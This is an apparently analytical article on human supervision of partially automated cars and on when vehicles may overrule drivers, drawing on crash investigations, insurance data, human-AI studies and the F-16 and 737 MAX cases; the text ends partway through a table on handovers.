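The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Her first irony, as Norman recounts in *The Human Side of Automation*, was that the more engineers automated a process, the more skilled and practised its human operators had to be. Automation takes over the easy parts, leaving the operator with the hard ones and without the daily practice that the easy parts used to provide. Norman expected that drivers who steer only in emergencies would likewise lose some of the skill they need to handle them.

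The problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. Pratt thought that in some ways the worst car would be one that needed its driver once every 200,000 miles. An owner who drives 13,500 miles a year and replaces the car every 100,000 miles would have to take over once in every two cars, or about once every 15 years.

Google met this problem much earlier, in the autumn of 2012, when it let several employees use self-driving Lexuses for the freeway part of their commute. It told them to pay attention all the time and filmed them. One turned all the way around to look for a phone charger on the back seat. Google's project, which later became Waymo, decided to build only cars that needed no human help. Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering, and the writer Melba Kurman describe the trial in Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*.

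Lipson and Kurman accept that people and machines work well together in some jobs, such as surgery with robotic arms. They think such a partnership needs clear and constant duties, which supervised driving lacks. The human may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to do all the driving for two seconds. Driving is also tedious, so people gladly leave it to the machine. Each side can then end up relying on the other, a failure that managers call split responsibility.

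Their main experimental evidence comes from Virginia Tech, where researchers put 12 people from the Detroit area on a test track for about three hours in cars that kept their lane and their distance. Seven of the 12 watched a DVD at some point while the lane-keeping software was on, and three read. Overall, the drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. They looked away for more than two seconds 3,325 times, or about once every 39 seconds for each driver. But the researchers had invited this behaviour by supplying reading matter and films, asking people to imagine a long trip, and seating a colleague beside them who was watching a DVD. The result shows that people will look away when they feel safe and have something to read or watch, but it doesn't prove that they would do the same on a busy road.

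Studies on public roads support the same conclusion, though. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews several in which drivers handled phones and screens more and looked away for longer with driver assistance on than when they drove themselves. In one, a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, led to considerably more distraction than its older one. This is close to direct evidence that *c* falls as *e* falls.

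More distraction may not lead to more crashes if drivers save their texting for easy stretches where the system works well. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, owners of such cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving themselves. Only crash records can show whether it is safer.

### Crashes with partial automation

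IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have studied partial automation (driver assistance that both steers and controls speed) and found little sign of a benefit. The most useful comparison is among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, because some had only emergency features and others could also steer themselves under supervision. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control brought no further reduction, and neither did ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring.

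Insurance claims include crashes on roads where drivers never switch the system on, which could hide a real benefit. If drivers use it for a tenth of their miles and it prevents a third of the crashes on those miles, their total falls by only about 3 percent. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore examined crash rates on particular kinds of road. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did crash less on freeways and similar roads than Rogues with only emergency features. But they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom use the system, so the difference is more likely due to something else about those cars or the people who bought them. BMWs from 2013 to 2017 with a comparable system did not have a statistically significant reduction in crashes compared with those that only had lane departure prevention.

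IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded in IIHS (2024) that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of these cars, but failing to find a benefit doesn't prove that none exists, and it isn't evidence of harm. The records would also show no clear benefit if the software prevented some crashes and inattention caused about as many. The cars are also old, and newer systems make fewer mistakes, and their drivers may watch them less.

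Two crashes in early 2024 show how a driver and a driver-assistance system can fail together. Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while they watch the road. One night in February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both cars. The NTSB did not find that the driver or the system had braked or steered in either crash.

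A human driver could have avoided both collisions. In each case the driver just ahead had swerved round the stationary vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The driver who hit the vehicles in San Antonio was looking at the car's central screen, and the one in Philadelphia was impaired and probably using her phone. Ford's emergency braking, a third safeguard, did nothing, probably because it could not handle a stationary car approached at highway speed at night.

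So the human and machine lapses were not independent, although the one-in-a-million calculation assumes they are. Sensors have trouble detecting a stopped car in the dark, and a distracted driver can easily miss one too. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to the distraction. The Philadelphia crash is less clear evidence against automation than the other crash, because an impaired driver might have crashed without automation.

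Earlier NTSB investigations of Tesla crashes had found the same pattern. In Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In every previous investigation of partial automation, the agency had included inattention stemming from overreliance among the probable causes. These cases show how supervision fails but not how often, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver takes over in time.

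### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers try to make human supervision more reliable by monitoring the driver. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel to check that someone is holding it. This doesn't show where the person is looking, and IIHS tests whether a weight hung on the wheel can fool the sensor. The newer method uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for too long, the car flashes a message, then adds a sound or vibration. Some carmakers go further. Tesla, for example, suspends use of its driver-assistance system for a week after repeated offences. Reimer calls driver monitoring the "glue" that holds human and machine expertise together.

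Ford had used a camera, so the BlueCruise crashes tested the better method. The San Antonio driver's last five seconds went like this:

| Looking at | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The car travelled about 167 metres in that time. He looked at the road for one second in total, in glances too short for him to recognise a stationary car. Ford's software still classed him as attentive, because it issued a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

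The camera failed in a different way with the Philadelphia driver. Two seconds before the crash, it photographed her facing forward with her eyes open and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a test driver sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

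Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter rules. It gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers who look away for three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Its tests also cover drivers looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have warned him.

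Catching the driver looking away might not have been enough. Ford's system warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and within about three seconds of the second warning he was looking at the screen again. More frequent warnings might have broken the habit, or he might have learned to ignore them. Shutting the system off after repeated warnings would at least have given him a reason to watch the road again.

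IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. Only one, the Lexus Teammate, earned an acceptable rating, and 11 were rated poor. The European Union has since required all new cars from July 2026 to have systems that warn distracted drivers. The NTSB has asked American regulators to set their own standard.

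A test-track trial at Volvo suggests that better cameras won't ensure that drivers step in when they need to. Mikael Ljung Aust, who studies driver behaviour there, found that warnings kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30 percent still let the car drive straight into an object, according to The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*. They told him afterwards that they had seen the object and trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late.

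The drivers were Volvo employees on a closed track, so they may have trusted the car more than customers would on a motorway. Even so, the result shows that drivers can look at a hazard without deciding to act, a distinction that monitoring tends to miss because a camera can check only where they are looking. A supervisor who watches a crash without acting has not caught the machine's error. In the formula, *c* was only about 70 percent on that track, even though the monitoring worked as intended.

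Ljung Aust and other safety experts concluded that drivers should do more of the steering, with the system gently guiding them. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering kept drivers more engaged but kept the car less precisely centred in its lane. Drivers and carmakers may both regard such a car as a worse product, which helps explain why hands-free systems sell. BlueCruise allowed drivers to steer along with it, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel.

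### People and software in other tasks

Research outside driving tests more broadly whether a human and a machine do better together than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

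On average the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Better performer alone | Pair compared with that performer |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

In one set of experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

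If this holds on roads, software would help a driver who drives better than it does, but letting a driver overrule software that drives better would make the driving worse. A passenger who could take the wheel of a Waymo would probably do harm on an ordinary city trip, but might help where a freeway lane is closed.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to driving, however. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A driver supervising a car gets no such prompt, may have only a second to act, and must first notice that a decision is needed. These differences should make supervision harder than the experiments suggest. But the experiments mostly measure average performance, while road safety depends on very rare events. A supervisor who makes a thousand ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be worth having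 if they correct one that would have killed somebody.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference to how well the pairs did. This matters for Fridman's design, which relies on showing drivers what the software is unsure about. Drivers also have less time to use such information than people at a desk.

They also wondered whether pairs would do better if each side did only the part of the task it was good at, which is close to what Reimer and Norman want for cars. Only three of the experiments fixed the division of labour in advance. Those pairs did slightly better (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a moderate loss or a large gain.

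### Letting the machine watch the person

All the evidence of failed supervision concerns people watching machines. Pratt proposed reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the machine watches. Toyota's Guardian follows this plan. It would warn or nudge the driver, and take over briefly if a crash was near. Steering keeps the driver occupied, and software doesn't get bored however seldom it has to act. The software's task is also smaller, because the person handles ordinary driving and the software is needed only in the most dangerous moments.

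The same formula applies when a machine supervises a person. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the person makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 300,000 miles, and that the machine catches half of those mistakes but causes one crash of its own every 10 million miles. The pair would then crash about once every 565,000 miles, or 47 percent less often than the person alone. Unlike a human supervisor, the machine won't necessarily catch a smaller share of mistakes when the driver it supervises improves.

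The evidence for a machine in this role is stronger than for a human supervisor, but most of it concerns simpler devices. The 8 percent reduction in Nissan's claims came from warnings and emergency braking, which work in the background while a person drives. There is much less evidence for Guardian. Pratt (2019), in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, said that Guardian could have prevented a three-car crash that a Toyota test car had recorded near San Francisco, or made it less severe. Engineers rebuilt the crash in simulation and on a track, and found that the best response was to accelerate out of the way. They had used the same crash to develop the system, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle other crashes.

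A machine backup can also miss what the driver misses. Ford's emergency braking was on in both BlueCruise crashes and did not activate in either. Drivers may also come to rely on the backup and look at their phones because they expect the car to brake for them. That temptation should be weaker for drivers who have to steer than for those with nothing to do, but the Volvo employees also had their hands on the wheel.

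Where driverless cars already work well, a guardian would have to prevent more than four in five of the injury crashes that people now have, and cause almost none itself, to match Waymo's 82 percent reduction. The Nissans' 8 percent measures property claims with technology from 2019 or earlier, so it understates what a modern system could do, but it is still far below 82 percent. Pratt's arrangement looks most useful on rural roads, in snow and on freeways, where people will keep driving for some time and no driverless fleet has shown that it can replace them.

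## Deciding when the vehicle may overrule the driver

A machine that guards a human driver, as Pratt proposed, must sometimes act without the driver's permission and even against the driver's wishes. The usual design rule for automation forbids this, giving people final authority because they bear final responsibility for safety. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, has a similar rule that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

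Industry, academics and the government have run Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project since 1991. Under its guidelines, an assistance system should follow the driver's intent, avoid encouraging too much trust, and let the driver override it even while it is acting. Inagaki (2011) reports in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that carmakers set up emergency braking to soften crashes, not to avoid them, because officials feared that drivers would stop watching the road if the car always braked for them.

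Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. A driver who relies on cruise control can relax for an hour, but one who relies on emergency braking gains a few seconds at most and has no time to step in if it fails. Few people would risk their lives for that. The argument is plausible when a person is driving, but weaker when the car also steers itself.

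### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that humans should not always have authority over the machine. A driver can misread a situation, or understand it correctly but have no time to act, and having full authority doesn't make that driver able to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan analysed two kinds of mistake. In one, a distracted driver fails to brake when the car ahead brakes hard. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind.

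In the braking case, the software has to judge whether there is a danger and whether the driver is already braking. It checks the driver only if it has found a danger, and acts only if it finds that the driver isn't braking. It can then sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Either judgement may be wrong, which gives three situations to consider:

| True situation | If the machine warns | If the machine brakes |
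| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger, driver not braking | Prevents the crash if the driver responds in time | Prevents the crash without the driver |
| Danger, driver already braking | A mistaken warning may confuse or annoy | The car may brake harder than the driver expected |
| No danger, driver not braking | A false warning costs trust | Another car may hit this one from behind |

Let *d* be the chance that the software recognises a real danger, *m* the chance that it notices the driver isn't braking, and *w* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. When there is a danger and the driver isn't braking, the chances of preventing the crash are:

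with a warning = *d* × *m* × *w*

with automatic braking = *d* × *m*

If *d* is 0.98, *m* is 0.99 and *w* is 0.6, a warning prevents 58 percent of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 97 percent. These values are invented, but braking would prevent at least as many of these crashes as a warning whatever the values, because *w* cannot exceed 1. On a clear road, however, the software is as likely to brake by mistake as to warn by mistake, and mistaken braking does more harm.

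The lane-change case is harder because the software has to infer what the driver is about to do, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It can then warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder to change lanes, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call the second response soft protection and the third hard protection.

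An invented example shows the choice between warning the driver and stiffening the wheel. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 lane changes are dangerous, and that the software detects 95 percent of all lane changes as they begin and judges the traffic correctly 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that drivers abandon the lane change after 70 percent of warnings and 85 percent of the times the wheel stiffens.

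| Response | Dangerous lane changes prevented | Safe lane changes disturbed | What the disturbance means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 63 | 4,745 | Annoyance |
| Soft protection | 77 | 4,745 | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 90 | 4,745 | The driver cannot change lanes |

Hard protection prevents 13 more dangerous lane changes than soft protection, but it also blocks 4,745 safe ones. In most of those cases the driver would only miss an exit, though a few of the blocked lane changes might have been swerves to avoid something in the road.

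Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the machine must be able to take control on its own initiative to avoid such crashes. Their equations support this well for braking. For lane changes, the case depends on how often the software is wrong, and they suggested letting the driver take authority back, as soft protection allows.

Drivers seem to see the two cases differently as well. In simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues, people readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection, even though the software never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan guess that people welcome help with something they have failed to do but resent being stopped from doing something they want to do.

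### How sure the machine has to be

Inagaki and Sheridan did not put numbers on the harms, so their model cannot settle how sure the software should be before it acts. A threshold follows once the harms have values. Let *p* be the chance that the driver will not avoid the crash, *L* the harm of the crash, *c* the harm of a needless intervention, and *e* the share of the crash harm that an intervention averts. (The letters *c* and *e* had other meanings in the formula for supervision.) If the machine does nothing, the expected harm is:

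*p* × *L*

If it intervenes, part of the crash harm remains, and there is a cost whenever the driver would have coped:

*p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Intervening does less harm when:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *e* × *L*)

With *c* = 5, *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.8, the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, or about 6 percent. The machine should therefore brake even when the driver would probably have avoided a crash, because a crash is much worse than a moment of needless braking.

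The same method explains why a car usually warns before it brakes. Suppose a needless warning does 0.5 units of harm, and a needed one averts 40 percent of the crash harm. Warning is then better than doing nothing once *p* passes about 1 percent, and braking is better than warning once *p* passes about 10 percent. As the crash gets closer, the driver has less time to respond, until a warning averts nothing. Braking then only has to be better than doing nothing, so its threshold drops from 10 percent to 6 percent.

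A threshold of 6 percent can be hard to reach because real emergencies are very rare. Suppose software checks the road once a second, and one check in 100,000 involves a danger the driver won't deal with. The software detects 95 percent of those dangers and gives a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. Over 10 million checks, it gives 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. After an alarm, *p* is about 9 percent, so the car should brake. If the software gave twice as many false alarms, *p* would be about 4.5 percent and the car should not brake.

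Yet one false alarm in 10,000 seconds is about one every three hours. Drivers whose cars braked hard for nothing that often would soon switch the system off, and it would then prevent no crashes. The value of *c* has to include this loss of trust, which a calculation about one incident leaves out. If this loss raises *c* from 5 to 20, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* that mistaken interventions by Toyota's Guardian would undermine trust and could cause new kinds of accident.

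### The last seconds before a crash

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 12 metres, which it would otherwise cover in 0.87 seconds. For a fixed obstacle, the last moment at which the brakes can still stop the car comes at:

time to the obstacle = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

To stop in time, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has to notice the obstacle at least 2.37 seconds before reaching it, or 33 metres away. If it appears between 12 and 33 metres ahead, only a machine that reacts almost instantly can stop in time. If the decision is left to the driver in that range, the car hits the obstacle unless the driver steers round it.

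Steering may still work when braking no longer does. The time a car needs to move sideways hardly depends on its speed. At a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it takes about 0.58 seconds to move one metre, which is sometimes enough to clear an obstacle. The braking time grows with speed:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment for a driver to notice and brake | Last moment to swerve by one metre |
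| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s | 2.02 s | 0.58 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 2.37 s | 0.58 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 3.24 s | 0.58 s |

At 30 km/h, the software can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve and still brake in time to stop the car. At 100 km/h, the driver can still avoid a collision by swerving more than a second after it has become too late to stop. Many drivers get close to a slow lorry before pulling out to overtake. A car that always braked 1.74 seconds before a predicted collision would brake for many drivers who were about to overtake, so designers make the system wait.

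The later a car starts braking, the faster it hits the obstacle. If braking starts 0.58 seconds before impact, a car doing 50 km/h still hits at about 29 km/h, though with only a third of its original energy, and a car doing 100 km/h hits at about 82 km/h. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that by waiting, software can collect more evidence and give fewer false alarms, but that a late warning is of little use to the driver. It therefore makes sense to warn early, on weak evidence, and to brake late, when the evidence is stronger.

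### From a warning to a full stop

Cars already have several ways of intervening, and they leave the driver with different amounts of authority. The details vary between models, but these are the usual arrangements:

| Intervention | What the machine does | What the driver can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Sounds, flashes or vibrates | Ignore it |
| Resistance | Pushes back through the accelerator pedal or steering wheel | Push harder |
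| Blended steering | Adjusts the driver's commands to keep the car within safe limits | Steer as usual inside those limits |
| Emergency braking | Brakes hard shortly before a likely crash | Often cancel it by pressing the accelerator or steering away |
| Stability control | Brakes single wheels and cuts engine power in a skid | Choose the direction of travel |
| Stopping for an unresponsive driver | Slows the car to a halt after repeated alarms | Cancel it by steering or using a pedal |

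Engineers call the second arrangement haptic shared control, because the driver feels the machine's input as a force. For example, the accelerator pedal may stiffen as the car approaches the one ahead. The force signals the software's intended action, and the driver can follow or overpower it. In a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared the steering with the software stayed on the road, while those who had left it to the software ran off.

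A guiding wheel has a small benefit in ordinary driving. Melman and colleagues (2017) found that simulator drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with a guiding wheel and 8.7 without one. They also drove faster with the guiding wheel, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have offset some of the safety gain.

Gentle steering forces also work poorly in a sudden emergency. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested simulator software that steered round a pedestrian or, in some trials, into oncoming traffic to imitate a fault. If the software were right in 99 percent of emergencies, their results would imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when it steered alone, 55 when it pushed the wheel strongly and 228 when it pushed gently. Letting the driver resist does more harm than good at that level of reliability. But every trial was an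 emergency, so these figures leave out needless swerves that the software might make on a clear road.

Toyota's Guardian is the most ambitious attempt at the third arrangement. The Toyota Research Institute calls its method "blended envelope control" and compares it to a modern fighter jet. The pilot's stick sends commands to software, which interprets what the pilot wants and adjusts the jet's control surfaces thousands of times a second to keep the aircraft stable and within safe limits, known as the envelope.

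A car's envelope is harder to compute because it depends on other road users as well as on grip and speed. A lane change that is safe now may be unsafe in two seconds if a motorcycle is approaching. Guardian therefore has to predict what everything around the car will do. Toyota aims to blend the driver's control with the machine's almost seamlessly, rather than switch between them. In the weighted average for shared steering, the driver's share *a* would stay close to 1 in the middle of the envelope and shrink towards its edge.

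Early tests of Guardian focused on detecting when a driver needed help. Radar and other sensors tracked the surroundings, and cameras inside the car followed the driver's head and gaze. During left turns across oncoming traffic, the software estimated whether the driver had spotted the hazard, but at that stage it did not intervene. Ryan Eustice, who led the work, told MIT Technology Review that the car might later explain to the driver why it had intervened, or mention a close call in which it hadn't. Toyota also planned to fit Guardian in driverless vehicles as a second safeguard, to check another company's software instead of a person.

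Stability control is an older, much simpler relative of this idea. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to slide, the system brakes one or more wheels to bring it back into line. Few people resent this, even though the system acts without the driver's permission, probably because drivers have only one brake pedal and could not do it themselves. Stability control carries out what the driver is trying to do, whereas hard protection in a lane change prevents the driver from doing it.

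Stopping for an unresponsive driver is different because the vehicle usually has many seconds to gather more evidence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a driver who has gone still is unconscious, and that a conscious driver would answer 95 percent of alarms. After one unanswered alarm the chance rises to 2 percent, after two to 29 percent and after three to 89 percent. These figures assume that each response is independent, which overstates the evidence, since someone with loud music on may miss all three alarms. A sharp tug on the brakes is harder to miss, and some systems use one before they stop the car.

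### What emergency braking and stability control have achieved

The largest study of emergency braking is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers. It linked the equipment of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 American states. It had no mileage for each car, so it compared crashes into the vehicle ahead with crashes that emergency braking could not affect. For example, if cars without the system ran into the vehicle ahead 60 times for every 100 of these other crashes, and cars with it did so 30 times, the estimated reduction would be 50 percent.

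| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking, running into the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning alone, leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
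| Warning plus lane keeping, leaving the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |

Emergency braking has also improved. It prevented 46 percent of the relevant crashes in cars from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. The weaker result for serious and fatal crashes fits the timing problem, since many of them happen at speeds too high for late braking to stop the car. PARTS also mentions impaired drivers as a possible reason. The system was less effective in bad weather and in large pickups.

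These figures cover every car built with the feature, including those whose drivers had switched it off and those in which it never reacted, so they do not directly measure *e* in the threshold formula. The effect of an actual intervention may well be larger.

The lane results only weakly support Inagaki and Sheridan's claim that intervening works better than warning the driver. Warnings alone had no clear effect, while cars that could also steer themselves back left the road slightly less often. The estimated effects were 2 and 5 percent, with overlapping margins of error, so the advantage of intervening is much less certain here than in the equations.

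CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) describes a newer study, in which General Motors and the University of Michigan examined more than 700,000 police-reported crashes of GM vehicles from 2020 to 2024. Emergency braking was associated with 57 percent fewer injury crashes, presumably of the kind it is meant to prevent, and lane keeping with 14 percent fewer. GM helped run this study of its own vehicles, but the braking figure is close to the 55 percent that the wider partnership found.

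Stability control has probably prevented more deaths per car. Charles Farmer of IIHS estimated in 2010 that it cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 49 percent and of a fatal crash with another vehicle by 20 percent. Newer estimates are hard to make because nearly all new American cars have had it since the 2012 model year, leaving few recent cars without it for comparison.

### Braking for nothing

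Needless braking, often called phantom braking, is the main harm to weigh against the benefits of letting the vehicle intervene. The best-known case proved fairly harmless. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into sudden slowing on clear roads, which covered about 695,000 Teslas. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within three seconds. The agency counted about 25,900 reports and identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator and carried on. New complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after software updates. However, the fault lay in cruise control and the systems built on it, not in emergency braking, which brakes harder.

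False emergency braking has caused crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers an estimated 295,125 Hondas and lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. For Daimler trucks, NHTSA listed 347 reports and 24 crashes. Thirteen incidents involved injuries. The form records one incident as fatal but gives the number of deaths as zero.

If the Hondas each travel 13,500 miles a year, they cover about 4 billion miles in total. At the national rate, about 13,000 of them would be in a police-reported crash each year. If a tenth of those would have hit the vehicle ahead without emergency braking, and the system prevents half of these collisions, it avoids roughly 650 crashes a year. Even if a hundred phantom-braking crashes went unreported for each one on file, the system would still prevent more crashes than it caused.

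The balance is less clear for heavy trucks. A truck that stops in a traffic lane is a serious obstacle to everyone behind it, so *c* is higher than for a car. The evidence can also be wrong for trivial reasons. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes trucks whose software failed to save a setting and then used a radar position too far to the left, so the truck could treat a vehicle in the next lane as if it were in the truck's path. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimated that only 0.1 percent had the fault, and nobody had reported an injury.

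### The F-16 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two aircraft show how much depends on how engineers limit a machine's authority. American F-16 fighters have had automatic ground-collision avoidance since 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

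In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a tight turn, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive above 4,000 feet, and he survived. By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

The designers' first goal was to "do no harm", their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the ground. Because the system waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have acted, *p* is close to 1 when it intervenes. A needless pull-up in open sky does little harm, and the pilot can override it. Intervening safely is harder in a car, because other road users move and the space beside the car may be occupied.

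Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but it kept starting again a few seconds after he stopped. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

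A single sensor's reading is weak evidence of a rare danger. If a real near-stall happened on one flight in a million and a sensor fault on one in 100,000, ten out of eleven readings of danger would be false. These rates are invented, but most readings of danger would be false whenever such faults are more common than the danger. If two sensors had to agree and their faults were independent, both would fail on only one flight in 10 billion.

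The pilots had formal authority over MCAS, since they could counter it with switches on the control wheel or cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. But an override is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it or lacks the strength and time to use it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what they were countering. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not easily move the tail back by hand.

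Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each event, whereas the old version could repeat a modest correction until the total was fatal. Its correction is also never too strong for the pilots to counter by pulling back on the control column.

### Time, evidence, driver state, severity and reversibility

The strongest reason to let the machine act alone is that the driver has too little time to react. If the driver can still respond to a warning, the machine should normally warn first. When only the machine can react quickly enough to prevent a crash, it should act without the driver's consent, because waiting for it would let the crash happen.

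The quality of the evidence limits when the vehicle may overrule the driver. Agreement between a camera and a radar is stronger evidence than either alone, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. In the BlueCruise crashes, both the steering system and the emergency braking failed when faced with a stationary car at night, so adding sensors does not always add independent evidence.

The driver's state affects *p* directly. A driver looking at the hazard who has begun to steer may have a plan, while one looking at a phone probably doesn't. This evidence can also be wrong, as the mistakes of Ford's camera showed. A driver's active resistance deserves particular weight. MCAS undid the captain's repeated corrections, even though they were good evidence that the software was wrong.

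Whether the vehicle should intervene depends on how severe the collision it is trying to prevent would be, and on how much harm the intervention itself could cause. The vehicle is justified in acting on weaker evidence to avoid hitting a pedestrian than to avoid scraping a bollard. But braking that is harmless on an empty road can cause a crash when a lorry is close behind, so a well-designed system would account for the traffic behind before it brakes.

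The harm a mistaken intervention can do depends on how easily it can be reversed. The brakes can be released within a moment, but a swerve into another lane cannot be undone once it has caused a collision. An intervention is easier to justify if it is brief, the driver can cancel it with an instinctive movement, and repeated interventions cannot add up to more than the driver can counter.

These criteria help with the driver who drifts over the centre line without signalling. Suppose a head-on crash does 100 of harm. A gentle push on the wheel averts half of that, and does 0.5 of harm when it is needless, because a driver who is steering around a fallen ladder can overpower it. Blocking the steering averts 90 percent, but does 30 of harm when it is needless, because the car may hit the ladder. The gentle push is worth making once the chance of a crash passes 1 percent, and blocking the steering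 is better only above about 42 percent. Open eyes and a firm grip should keep the estimate well below 42 percent, while closed eyes, a slack grip and an oncoming car could push it above.

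## Deciding when control may go back to the driver

Emergency braking lasts a second or two, and the driver is already driving when it begins. A Level 3 car may have driven for an hour while the person behind the wheel watched a film. When the car reaches a limit, it has to hand control to someone who doesn't know what is on the road.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose such a car is on a motorway, heading for roadworks that its system cannot handle. The handover has five steps, and any of them can fail:

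| Step | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The system predicts that it will reach a limit | It doesn't recognise the roadworks, so it never asks for help |
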